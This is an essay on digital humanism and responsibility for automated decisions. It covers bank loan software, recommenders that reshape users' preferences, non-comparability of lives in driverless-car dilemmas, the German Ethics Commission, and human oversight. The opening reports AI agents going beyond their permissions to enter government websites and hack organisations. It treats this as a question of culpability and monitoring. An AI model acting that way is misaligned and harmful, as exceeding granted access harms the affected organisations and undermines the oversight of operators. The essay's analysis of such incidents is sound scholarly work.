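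Showing that a culpability gap is real requires ruling out simpler explanations. Somebody must have had the task of preventing this kind of harm, had enough time and authority to do it, and done it properly. Neither tests nor earlier incidents can have given anyone reason to expect this kind of failure. The decision to use the system must have been reasonable given what people did not know about it. And somebody would have to have been answerable for the harm if a person had done the same work, since otherwise it may be an accident.

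The delay in the Medicare case fails this test because staff knew about the incident and could have reported it. Only OpenAI has the records needed to judge whether the access passes. They would show whether staff had seen agents go beyond their permissions before June, whether anyone proposed closer monitoring, and why the company did not have it. OpenAI introduced real-time monitoring within a few months, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

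A careful comparison with other companies would also help. Anthropic, a competitor, told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no such access to Australian government websites. But its agents had hacked organisations elsewhere, so the difference may be due to luck or to the tasks it set them. If companies with stricter precautions had clearly fewer incidents, this would be evidence that the others had been careless. If they had just as many, it would be more plausible that nobody could have prevented the incidents, though one could then ask whether anyone should run such agents.

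Whether anyone is responsible can also change with time. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents had done things people had not intended. Even if nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen in June that an agent would enter a government portal, its staff have known since August that this can happen, so they could not plead ignorance if it happened again.

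## Critics of the humanism in digital humanism

Both sides in the dispute over responsibility gaps want people to answer for automated decisions wherever they can. Another group of critics shares that aim but thinks digital humanists misunderstand people and their relation to technology.

Many of these critics are critical posthumanists. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, credits humanism with undeniable cultural, moral and scientific achievements. He objects to its exclusivity and hubris, because humanists needlessly define people as radically different from animals and technical objects. Other writers use "posthumanism" for the forecast that a super-intelligent AI will make human beings obsolete. Critical posthumanism doesn't include that forecast, and digital humanists reject it.

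### A posthumanist reading from within

Erich Prem, a researcher at the University of Vienna, takes part in the digital humanist movement himself. Prem (2024), in *Principles of digital humanism*, sums it up in five principles:

- Digital technology changes people and their lives.
- It must protect people and the environment.
- It should strengthen democracy and society.
- People can shape it.
- Machines are not people.

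He concludes that digital humanism is itself "a type of critical post-humanism" because digital humanists criticise computer scientists for concentrating on the individual user, discuss colonialism and the underrepresentation of women online, and have begun to consider the environment. He prefers the Latin idea of *humanitas*, in the sense of kindness and care, to the search for a feature that makes people human.

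Prem accepts the charge that humanists have excluded people, but not the charge that they exaggerate the difference between people and technical objects, since his last principle affirms that difference. He admits that this leaves a paradox. Computer science offers a model of practically everything, including living beings, in numbers and rules, yet digital humanists want to keep a special place for people and have not yet managed to say exactly where the boundary lies.

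Coeckelbergh (2024), in *What is digital humanism?*, writes as a "critical friend" of the movement. He finds six components in it: a picture of the human, a demand for control over technology, a demand that technology follow human values, cooperation between disciplines, a community, and a political programme. He calls the picture of the human a "negative anthropology" because humanists since at least Descartes have defined people as not being machines. Such a definition depends on what current machines can do, so if people are special because they can answer a letter sensibly, they become less special as software gets better at it.

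Coeckelbergh argues for a more critical, more posthumanist and more political digital humanism. He thinks technologies are already political because they have political consequences and develop under particular political and social conditions. In the case of the bank that refused Anna, this view would shift attention from whether a person or a program made the decision to who set the bank's lending policy and whether customers had any influence on it.

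### Whether technology is merely a tool

Lucci and Osti (2024), in *Exit (digital) humanity*, quote the claim in the 2023 German edition of Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's book that digital technologies are "merely tools for shaping our lives" and change neither the essence of man nor the human condition. Lucci and Osti take this to mean that no technology can change how its users feel or see themselves. They call this an "essentialist model" of the human being. Their own "entangled model" holds that people become who they are partly through the tools they use. One of their examples is the car. Once most people drive, a society needs roads, fuel and factories, and cities spread into suburbs, where people can live far from their work but can hardly choose not to drive.

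Philosophers call this influence technological mediation. Peter-Paul Verbeek uses the example of ultrasound in pregnancy. A scan can reveal a serious condition before birth, so parents may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Earlier parents could only wait. Refusing the scan is also a decision. The parents still make the decisions, but the scanner changes what they can decide, and therefore what others may ask them to justify.

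Pezzano (2024) addresses the question in *Are we done with (Wordy) manifestos?* by comparing the Vienna Manifesto with the Onlife Initiative's *Onlife Manifesto*. The Onlife Initiative was a multidisciplinary group of scholars that included Luciano Floridi, whose theory of artificial agents came up earlier. Züger writes in *Attention please* that the group's guiding question was what it means to be human in a hyperconnected era, and that Floridi hoped the manifesto would prompt new concepts.

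Pezzano finds the roots of both manifestos in Renaissance humanism. In his reading, the Vienna Manifesto holds that rationality and freedom make people human, and that designers should build the resulting values into technology. Floridi instead bases human dignity on a deficiency. He calls people "nature's beautiful glitch" because they are unfinished and so can become many different things.

Pezzano wants to go further than either. He calls digital humanists "extroverted" if they mainly ask how people can make technology more humane, and "introverted" if they ask how technology changes people, especially the way they think. An introverted digital humanist has to give up three prejudices: that people and technologies are separate from the start, that people are users and technologies are tools, and that technologies may shape the body but not the mind. His main evidence is that Renaissance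 humanism could hardly have flourished without cheap printed books, so a technology helped form the kind of reason that humanists defend. He also suggests replacing written manifestos with one that people could play as a video game.

The history of printing supports his claim that technology shapes minds, but it does not show that the next technology will shape them well. In *Cyber Humanism in Education*, Adorni (2025) also denies that AI systems are neutral tools, and worries that students will hand over reasoning to software they only partly understand. Calling that a loss requires a standard such as independent judgement, which the older humanists also valued.

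### A recommender that changes its user

A hypothetical case shows how a system can change the preferences it supposedly serves. Ben uses a video service marketed as a tool for finding what he likes. Its software recommends the kind of video it predicts will keep him watching longest.

| | Cookery videos | Political quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes Ben watches if he clicks | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that he clicks, at first | 50% | 40% |
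| Expected minutes per recommendation, at first | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that he clicks, after three months | 30% | 60% |
| Expected minutes per recommendation, after three months | 3 | 12 |

At first Ben clicks on cooking more often, but he spends longer on quarrels, so the software recommends quarrels. After three months of them, he has come to like quarrels and lost some of his interest in cooking. The company can now truthfully say that its recommendations match his preferences, although its software helped produce those preferences.

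This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, even if the software only predicts the next video. If engineers trained the software to maximise Ben's viewing over a whole year, it could also learn to favour videos that change him, since he now watches a quarrel for 12 minutes instead of 8.

The evidence on how strongly real recommenders change people's political attitudes is mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered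 the feeds of X users for ten days. Showing them more or fewer hostile partisan posts moved their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Both experiments were too short to show what years of use do to someone like Ben.

Digital humanists can reply that "tool" describes who is responsible, not what effects a thing has. A cigarette changes what a smoker wants, but nobody thinks that it shares the blame with its manufacturer. They can also say that a recommender changes Ben's wishes without removing his capacity to weigh reasons, which is what they mean by his essence. This is a good reply, but those who make it can no longer claim that technology is *merely* a tool. Nida-Rümelin has to give up that claim anyway, because he warns that people may start to see themselves as machines, which assumes that technology can change their self-understanding.

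### Structural rationality

Nida-Rümelin's theory of reason could help explain what is wrong with Ben's evenings. Economists often call a choice rational if it best satisfies the person's preferences at that moment. Nida-Rümelin thinks this is too narrow. On his theory of structural rationality, an action is rational if it fits into a larger pattern of actions that the person has good reason to want.

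The pattern can extend over time. A smoker may expect more pleasure than harm from each cigarette, but she has reason to refuse the next one because it is part of a life of smoking, which she doesn't want. The pattern can also include other people. A fisherman may catch more if he ignores the quota on a lake, but he has reason to respect it as his part in a practice that he wants everyone to follow. Ben, too, may enjoy each quarrel more than switching off and still not want to spend three hours a night quarrelling.

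Nagl (2022), in *Digital Technology*, agrees with digital humanists that human action differs from its imitation by AI, but he considers structural rationality quite problematic. He contrasts instrumental rationality, usually understood as finding the means to given ends, with Kant's practical reason, which also judges the ends. A Kantian would object to structural rationality because actions can fit together perfectly and still be wrong. A bank that refuses everyone from a poor district, year after year, acts consistently, and its managers may want this pattern. The video service might also change Ben's idea of a good life until the quarrels fit into it. If rationality were only a matter of fit, neither the managers nor Ben would have made a mistake.

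Nagl wants to improve digital humanism with the work of two American Kantians, Barbara Herman and Allen Wood. Herman argues that people must notice which features of a situation matter morally before they can apply a principle to it. Wood argues that every person has a dignity that does not depend on anyone's purposes. On either view, the bank's managers are wrong because of how they treat the applicants, even if their policy is consistent.

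Nida-Rümelin can answer that a consistent set of wishes is not enough. For him, promises, rights and duties are reasons whether or not someone wants to follow them, and a rational pattern has to take account of them. This meets the objection, but it also means that the applicants' rights, rather than the structure of the managers' actions, explain why the bank is wrong.

### Edward Lee and the limits of control

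Intersticia's *Digital Humanism Vienna* (2022) picks out two sentences of the Vienna Manifesto that are hard to reconcile. One describes a "co-evolution of technology and humankind". The other calls for people to shape technologies "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans". If technology and people evolve together, technology shapes people whether or not they allow it.

Edward Lee, who co-wrote the Manifesto, develops the idea of co-evolution furthest. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte (2024), in *Do we really need a “Digital Humanism”?*, report that he rejects "digital creationism", the belief that technology results from intelligent design from above. Because users' reactions also influence how a technology develops, Lee thinks it naive to rely on teaching ethics to engineers and puts more hope in educating the public.

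Buongiorno and Chiaramonte object that this amounts to deregulation, although the Manifesto demands effective rules. If users share responsibility for bad technology, companies can claim to bear less of it. The objection is fair against the policy they attribute to Lee, but co-evolution does not require that policy. Prem points out that people do not fully control nature either, yet they farm and breed animals. For example, no single breeder planned the breathing problems of flat-faced dogs, which developed over generations as breeders and buyers chose the puppies they liked, but a legislator can still forbid breeding from dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, a legislator could forbid video services from selecting videos by viewing time, even if nobody planned what this did to Ben.

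Ben's clicks helped train the software, so he is one of the causes of what it became. But he did not know what his clicks would do, and unlike the company's engineers, he could not change the software's goal. Co-evolution makes many people causally responsible for what software becomes, but they are not all equally to blame.

Digital humanists also disagree about economics. The Manifesto calls for restoring competition in markets that technology monopolies dominate. *What Is Digital Humanism?* (Fuchs, 2022) calls for a "Radical Digital Humanism", and Coeckelbergh notes that Fuchs questions the capitalist system itself. Prem finds liberal, social democratic, conservative and mildly Marxist positions in the movement. He adds that companies have started to adopt digital humanism, but mostly as a call for inclusive and easy-to-use products, and that they find limits on their own power harder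 to accept.

### Who counts as "the human"

Buongiorno and Chiaramonte accuse digital humanists of treating humanity as a homogeneous group with universal values. Lucci and Osti think the word "humanity" describes a modern individual and citizen of a liberal capitalist state, modelled on European men. They trace parts of this picture to the first settled farmers. Settled life began around the twelfth millennium BC and covers only about 5 per cent of our species' history. But settled people invented writing, and described their own way of life as the human one and outsiders as barbarians.

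Some of this evidence is weak. Lucci and Osti read a passage about parents' special duties to their children as a defence of families based on blood ties, but adoptive parents have the same duties. The origin of a value also does not settle whether it is valid. A right not to be tortured may have entered law in a few countries first, but prisoners everywhere have the same reason to want it.

The charge is more serious when it concerns power, because "human control" does not specify who has the control and who is harmed by the mistakes. Suppose the bank's supplier designed its name-matching software for European surnames. A very large share of Vietnamese people are called Nguyen, so the software would confuse Vietnamese customers with one another far more often than it confuses other customers. The bank could have a loan officer confirm every refusal and claim that humans remain in control,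 but the errors would still mainly affect Vietnamese customers.

Prem concedes that humanists often had the white European academic man in mind. He wants designers to include other cultures and feminist positions, and he accepts that some technologies may need limits for cultural reasons. In his lecture slides, *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, he calls digital humanism "anti-colonialist" and "not essentialist". Lucci and Osti also complain that the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* addresses academics, industrial leaders and politicians more than ordinary citizens. Its plain-language version partly answers this by asking for broad public involvement, "not only experts".

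The best defence of humanism is that excluded people have often appealed to a common humanity themselves, for instance when they demanded the vote or an end to slavery. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte, too, regard freedom and equality as fundamental to a democratic society. But digital humanists have to include the people they speak for. According to Prem, the Manifesto's academic authors all worked at universities in five European countries and the United States.

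### Animals and the environment

Buongiorno and Chiaramonte also object that digital humanists place people above machines and, by implication, above the rest of the living world. They cite Christopher Stone's essay *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), in which he asked how the law could represent parts of nature that cannot speak for themselves. They add that the carbon footprint of AI and other digital technologies makes the present digital economy unsustainable, even if each product serves its users well.

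Prem's principles already include protection of the environment, and Werthner, Schiaffonati and Ghezzi (2023), in *Digital Humanism: The Time is Now*, include the relationship with nature among those the movement studies. Prem admits that the environmental effects of digital systems are hard to calculate, because the systems use energy but can also help save it.

This only partly answers the objection, because people can protect nature purely for their own benefit. Suppose a data centre warms a river and kills its fish, while the nearby villages get their water and food elsewhere. If only people matter, the operator has done little wrong. Digital humanists can avoid this conclusion by holding that the fish matter for their own sake. That position would not change their view of who can be blamed.

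### Principles without instructions

Someone who accepts all five principles may still not know what to build. Prem writes that digital humanism cannot yet serve directly as a guideline for developing IT systems and lacks proposals for alternative technologies. He thinks it may be more successful at setting limits and informing the public.

His slides give the example of two electric scooter systems. One alerts riders when they are on the pavement and leaves the decision to them. The other uses the scooter's location to control its speed. The principles support both designs, so a designer who values the rider's autonomy will choose the alert, and one who wants to protect pedestrians will choose the speed control.

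Prem replies that ethics can clarify the consequences of a choice but does not lead to one correct design, so designs should remain open to democratic debate. This is reasonable for the scooters, because a town council can weigh the riders' freedom against the pedestrians' safety. He also lists planned outputs of EUDHIT, the European project behind the plain-language Manifesto, including indicators for states and organisations, an investment framework and an analysis of gaps in EU policy.

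These will help only if someone can fail them. A principle gives guidance only if it rules out something somebody wants to build. "Technology must serve people" rules out very little, since even the makers of Ben's video service could claim that it serves him. The Manifesto's clause on decisions rules out more, because a bank that followed it could not let software refuse loans with no employee involved. An indicator that counted how many refusals employees had examined, and how many of those they had changed, would be more demanding still.

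### Which objections affect responsibility

Only an extreme version of the entangled model threatens the claim that people alone are responsible. Lucci and Osti take an example from the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris, in which a prehistoric toolmaker strikes flakes from a stone. On Malafouris's view, the stone is part of the toolmaker's intention, because it helps to determine where he strikes next and he is not carrying out a plan formed beforehand. A loan officer's intention to refuse Anna might similarly consist partly of the score on his screen.

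Even if this is right, it does not follow that the score shares the blame. Anna can ask the officer why he trusted it, but the score cannot give her reasons. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte do not draw that conclusion either. They accept that machines have some agency, but reject theories that put people and objects on the same level, and want people to remain able to take responsibility for the consequences.

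If technology shapes what people want and can decide, as the more modest claim holds, it affects how much responsibility each person has. Nida-Rümelin himself holds that responsibility requires some self-determination. If the video service changed Ben's goals without his knowledge, he is less responsible for his wasted evenings, and the people who chose viewing time as the target are more responsible. An officer whose screen has no way to report a mistaken identity is less to blame for the refusal than the manager who ordered the screen.

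The other objections do not refute the claim, but they change its consequences. If "the human" hides differences of power, the bank has to answer to the customers its software confuses most often, not just to those it had in mind. Concern for animals and rivers adds to the harms that people must answer for, but people are still the only ones who can answer for them. Nagl's objection is about how people should judge their reasons, and he agrees that machines do not judge reasons at all. Vague principles are a practical danger, because if nobody can say what the bank should have done, Anna cannot show who failed to do it.

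## Whether a calculation may weigh one person's life against another's

Digital humanism includes a principle that Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call non-comparability, which rules out some systems people might want to build. Under this principle, nobody may offset one person's life or basic rights against gains to others. They conclude that some decisions should not be left to software that maximises a total, however well it does so.

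### The expected-value rule

For each option a, such software takes every possible outcome o, multiplies its value v by its probability p, and adds up the results:

EV(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o)

It then chooses the option with the highest expected value, EV. Engineers can adjust the values and probabilities, which determine the choice. The values can represent profit or the preservation of nature as well as human welfare. Utilitarians, who want people to maximise the total welfare of everyone affected, use the rule with welfare as the value.

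The book's main example comes from the film *I, Robot*. A detective called Spooner and a girl called Sarah are in separate cars sinking in a river, and a robot can rescue only one of them. It estimates that Spooner has a 45 per cent chance of survival and Sarah 11 per cent. It pulls Spooner out, although he shouts at it to save Sarah, and she dies. He later says that 11 per cent was "more than enough" and that a human being would have known that.

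If each survivor counts as 1, the expected value is 0.45 for rescuing Spooner and 0.11 for rescuing Sarah. In a hundred accidents with these odds, a robot that always chose the adult would save about 45 people, and one that always chose the child would save about 11. Counting years of life instead would not change the choice. If Spooner had 40 years left and Sarah 70, the expected values would be 18 and 7.7 years. The robot would choose Sarah only if her survival counted more than about four times as much as his. An engineer who agreed with Spooner could set the values that way, but the robot would still be comparing lives.

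### Separate persons

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's other examples involve sacrificing one person to benefit others. A badly injured young motorcyclist arrives at a hospital, and his organs could save several other patients. The doctors must still do everything they can to save him. A judge may not convict someone he believes is innocent, even if the conviction would prevent many crimes. In a 2017 essay, Nida-Rümelin adds that a minister may not have a hijacked airliner shot down, even to save thousands of people.

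The explanation comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. A woman may put up with two hard years of study alongside her job because she expects to benefit later. If the doctors killed the motorcyclist, total well-being might be higher, but no single person would experience that total. Other people would get the benefit, and he would get nothing in return.

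The film is a weaker example than the hospital because the robot cannot rescue both people, and it neither uses Sarah nor puts her in danger. If lives were strictly incomparable, neither Sarah's youth nor Spooner's better odds could count in deciding whom to save. The American philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that a rescuer who cannot save everyone may toss a coin to give each person an equal chance. A robot that did this would save 28 people on average in a hundred such accidents, 17 fewer than if it followed the odds. That is a large loss of life to accept in order to avoid comparing people. The principle is more plausible as a ban on sacrificing people than as a ban on choosing whom to rescue.

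However, the robot ignored Spooner's request to save Sarah. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accept that people may give up an advantage for someone else, so the robot could have saved her because he asked it to, without comparing the two lives.

### Dilemmas and guilt

On this view, non-comparability leaves some situations without a satisfactory solution. Other conflicts can be resolved, as when a promise to help a friend move house gives way to a mother's illness. But in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp officer makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. Whatever she does, she fails at least one of them, and she never forgives herself.

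The British philosopher Bernard Williams invented a similar case. Jim, a traveller in South America, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' leader offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other. Under the expected-value rule, Jim should clearly accept, because nineteen captives survive if he does and none if he refuses. Williams thought that accepting might well be right, but he objected to any theory that made the answer obvious.

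Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that computers cannot model such choices because they deliver unambiguous results. For an optimiser, the worst conflict is a tie, which it can settle at random. This is a fair point about the expected-value rule, but not about computers in general. An engineer could write software that reports that both options violate a duty and neither is better, and leaves the choice to a person.

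Software presumably would not feel guilty afterwards. Danaher considers machines' ability to spare people such guilt an advantage, but digital humanists see guilt as a fitting response to failing to meet an obligation. Even so, a hospital that followed the software's advice could acknowledge the obligation by apologising to the family.

### Deciding before the crash

Driverless cars make the question practical. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that people decide how a driverless car will respond in a crash when they program it, and that nobody makes a decision in the seconds before the crash. Legislators, the manufacturer and individual programmers may all have taken part in the earlier decision. People also decide in advance for a car that learns from examples, because they determine which responses are correct and when the car has learned enough.

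In one of their cases, six people walk into the road without looking, and a self-driving car can avoid them only by seriously injuring its passenger or a pedestrian on the pavement. Software that minimised injuries would swerve. The authors find it unfair to make an innocent person suffer for other people's carelessness, and they deny that the injury would just be bad luck, since somebody would have programmed the car to cause it. They also warn about false incentives, because if cars steered towards whichever vehicle protected its passengers best, buyers would have a reason to choose less safe vehicles.

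If people decide in advance, somebody should be able to answer for a crash. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) ask whether legislators should limit manufacturers' liability so that it does not hold back safer cars. They think it would be fair to blame a user for not intervening only if she had a real chance to do so. They prefer that users share the costs of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, without having to intervene. All users take the same small risk, and it is a matter of luck whose car kills somebody.

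Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also reply to the philosopher Patrick Lin, who worried that driverless cars would trade some lives for others. Even if fewer people died overall, some of the dead would be people whom human drivers would not have killed. They answer that nobody knows beforehand who these people will be, and that the cars are in everyone's interest if they lower everyone's risk. The German government's advisers soon used the same argument.

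### The German Ethics Commission

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry managers and a Catholic bishop. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Nida-Rümelin spoke to the commission about dilemmas but was not a member. The commission published twenty rules (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). Under these rules, regulators should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and manufacturers should design them so that dilemmas do not arise. If a crash is unavoidable, the car must protect people ahead of animals or property.

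Rule 9 forbids any distinction between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". This looks like a contradiction, because software that reduces the number of victims seems to offset some against others.

The Commission's explanation depends on assessing the risk before anyone knows who will be in danger. Suppose a country has a million road users, and its driverless cars get into four situations a year in which braking is not enough. Each time, the car will kill three people if it stays in its lane and one person if it swerves. Staying in lane would kill twelve people a year, and swerving would kill four. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of these positions, a policy of swerving cuts each person's yearly risk from 12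 in a million to 4 in a million. Even the four who die had reason to want this policy at the start of the year. The Commission compares such a policy to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone although a few people suffer harm and nobody knows in advance who they will be.

This argument holds only if the programming reduces everyone's risk equally, as the Commission requires. Suppose that the groups of three are always car passengers, and that the single victims always come from 200,000 people who walk to work. Swerving then raises the walkers' yearly risk from zero to 20 in a million. They would be put at risk to make the passengers safer, so it could not be argued that they had agreed in their own interest. Rule 9 therefore also says that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

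The Commission contrasts all this with a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that shooting down a plane would treat the innocent passengers as mere instruments. In the TUM interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the Commission says the people on the plane are identifiable, whereas programmers do not know who the victims of a future crash will be.

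Not knowing the victims cannot be the whole explanation, however. In 1975 the British philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery that kills randomly chosen healthy people so that their organs can save a larger number of patients. The lottery might lower everyone's risk of death, and nobody knows in advance whom it will pick, yet non-comparability forbids it. To rule it out, the Commission also needs the court's idea that nobody may use a person merely as an instrument.

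A car that brakes earlier or keeps a greater distance reduces injuries without using anyone as a means. It is harder to say whether swerving into one pedestrian to spare three uses him in this way. His death does not help the three, who would be as safe if the pavement were empty. But the car redirects the danger towards someone who was safe. The Commission calls it wrong to kill one person to save several, but adds that if several lives are already in immediate danger, it may be reasonable to require the course that kills the fewest people. It reports that its members did not reach a consensus and asks for further study.

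The Commission was also reluctant to turn court judgments into software. In 1951 the German lawyer Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon away from a passenger train and kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. The Commission similarly holds that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. In such cases a court excuses one person, after the event, for a decision made under pressure. A programmer has plenty of time and writes a rule for thousands of cars, so she cannot claim the same excuse.

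### The law of 2021

In 2021 Germany allowed driverless vehicles to operate regularly on public roads, at first within approved areas. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the bill behind the law, presents this as the step from testing to normal use. The law requires an accident-avoidance system and adopts some of the Commission's rules. In 2022 the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr set technical requirements in a decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*.

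| Question | Commission's rules, 2017 | Law of 2021 and decree of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| May a car injure a person to protect property? | No | No, because human life has the highest priority |
| May it consider age or gender? | No | No, it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics |
| May it hit one person to save several? | No offsetting of victims, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No explicit rule |
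| May it put its passengers first? | They need not sacrifice themselves, but they must not sacrifice uninvolved people | It must not rank other people's protection below theirs |

Lawyers sometimes call the rule about passengers the "Mercedes rule", because a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their occupants first.

The legislators left open the question the Commission could not agree on. But a car that always brakes in its lane also follows a policy about who gets hurt, so the manufacturer must choose a policy even if the law does not set one. Many German lawyers think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity already forbids offsetting one life against another. If they are right, the manufacturer has less freedom than the statute suggests.

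### The crash record of driverless cars

Refusing to let software optimise may itself cause deaths. The best evidence is about Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in American cities. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the researchers started with 736 crashes of automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and kept the 22 per cent that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human driver.

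Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over the roughly 50 million miles in the study, human drivers would have had about 203 crashes, compared with Waymo's 64. Waymo also had 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Its crash rate ranged from 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix to 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

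Waymo's own figures cover more miles. Waymo (2026) claims that at least 841 people avoided injury over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the company's estimate of 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Even this distance is short for comparing deaths, because at the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths.

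The comparison may also overstate how safe the cars are. As Jacobs notes, the average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The results also do not extend to other companies, since only Waymo disclosed its mileage, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

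Infobae cites critics who think that such figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. If they are right, this would support Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's claim that assistance systems could provide all the safety benefits of automation while the driver stays responsible. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare Waymo's cars with attentive drivers in new cars with the best assistance systems, on the same streets. If Waymo's cars still had far fewer crashes, insisting on a responsible driver would lead to more injuries.

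But the figures don't measure how the cars would choose between victims. A car can avoid crashes by monitoring the road constantly and braking early, without comparing the value of people's lives. The evidence therefore supports allowing driverless cars, which the Commission accepts, but not letting them sacrifice one person for several. Even if software that traded lives saved a few more people, most of the benefit might be available without it.

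### Rights as constraints

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that optimisation is incompatible with individual rights. This is true if the software considers every option, but engineers can exclude some options before it calculates anything. The rule then becomes:

Choose the a in P with the highest EV(a),

where P contains only the options that violate nobody's rights. Hospital software of this kind could plan operations so as to save as many patients as possible. Killing the motorcyclist would not be in P, so it would not matter how many people his organs could save. A bank could similarly maximise its profit from loans under the constraint that its software must not use ethnic origin or anything that stands in for it.

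Constraints are harder to write when harm is possible but not certain. Every car journey carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian. If the software had to avoid any such chance, the car could never be driven. If it may accept a chance of one in 100 million but not one in a million, whoever set that limit has weighed pedestrians' lives against other people's journeys. Legislators already do this when they allow cars to drive through a town at 50 kilometres per hour instead of 30.

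If non-comparability forbids every trade between lives and other goods, it also forbids ordinary traffic. Digital humanists can repeat the Commission's argument about equal risk and reply that most people both benefit from traffic and bear its risks. That argument is less convincing for someone who never uses a car and lives beside a busy road.

### Learning from examples

Developers can also train a car to respond as careful drivers do, without specifying a value for each outcome. The training still minimises a quantity, usually the difference between the car's responses and the drivers', but the finished system need not rank outcomes on a single scale.

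A theorem that Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld themselves mention gives a way to check whether a car is maximising a utility function. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a numerical scale, called a utility function, can represent someone's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. For example, a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If a trained car hits a fence rather than a parked van, a parked van rather than a hedge, and a hedge rather than a fence, its choices break this condition. No utility function fits them, so the car isn't maximising one.

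A car that imitates human drivers does not necessarily respect rights. It may copy drivers who protect themselves at the expense of cyclists, and nobody may notice until it does the same. With explicit constraints, the public at least knows what the manufacturer has ruled out.

### Bad judgement and forbidden trades

The book objects both that machines cannot judge, which depends on the claim that they lack understanding, and that nobody may trade one person's life for another's. In *I, Robot*, a computer called VIKI locks people in their homes and has those who resist killed, so that humanity as a whole will survive. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that her morality is wrong, and also that she could not think morally because she is only software. But a human dictator with the same plan would be just as wrong, however well he understood what he was doing.

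If nobody may trade one person's life for others', putting a person in charge does not make the trade permissible. A surgeon may not kill the motorcyclist for his organs either, and software that cannot select this option may be safer than a surgeon who can. A more accurate count of the lives saved does not make the killing permissible, so better performance does not answer this objection.

If the problem is judgement, how well the program performs matters more, and so does the kind of decision it makes. A program can follow a rule that puts people before property without understanding why. It is much harder to write a rule for deciding whether the six people in the road were careless or running from a fire, or whether Anna's letter to the bank is honest. The objection about judgement is strongest in these cases, although Anna's case need not involve a risk to anyone's life.

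People choose the rule for a driverless car long before a crash, so they can use their own judgement. They still have to decide whether the car may turn towards one person to save three. In the Moral Machine experiment, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked more than two million people online about such crashes, and most respondents preferred to save the larger number. This does not settle what is permissible, because a majority cannot give away a minority's rights. Their preference would be better evidence if they had known that they were as likely to be the one person as any of the three, because they would then have been accepting a risk themselves and not just imposing it on somebody else.

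## Whether people who oversee automated decisions control them

Digital humanists usually want someone to oversee a system's individual decisions, even when people have chosen its rules in advance. This oversight protects people like Anna only if the overseer notices and corrects the software's mistakes. Over decades of research, psychologists and accident investigators have found that overseers often fail to do this.

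### What an overseer needs

Suppose Anna's bank appoints a loan officer to confirm or overturn every refusal. He needs to understand what the score is based on and how it can go wrong. He needs the authority to change the result and time to read the file. He also needs information besides the score that could give him a reason to disagree, and a job in which disagreeing does not count against him.

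Buddeberg lists similar conditions. The overseer must be familiar with the particular system, understand its proposals, be able to weigh the moral and legal aspects of each case, and work without time pressure. She supports human oversight but doubts that organisations can often find and deploy people who meet these conditions.

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. In the earlier example, the software refuses 20,000 applications a year, about 100 of them because of mistaken identity. If the officer spends ten minutes on each file, the work takes about 3,300 hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs. At two minutes per file it takes under 700 hours, but he would barely have time to compare names, addresses and dates of birth. A bank that bought the software to save on staff has a reason to prefer the shorter review.

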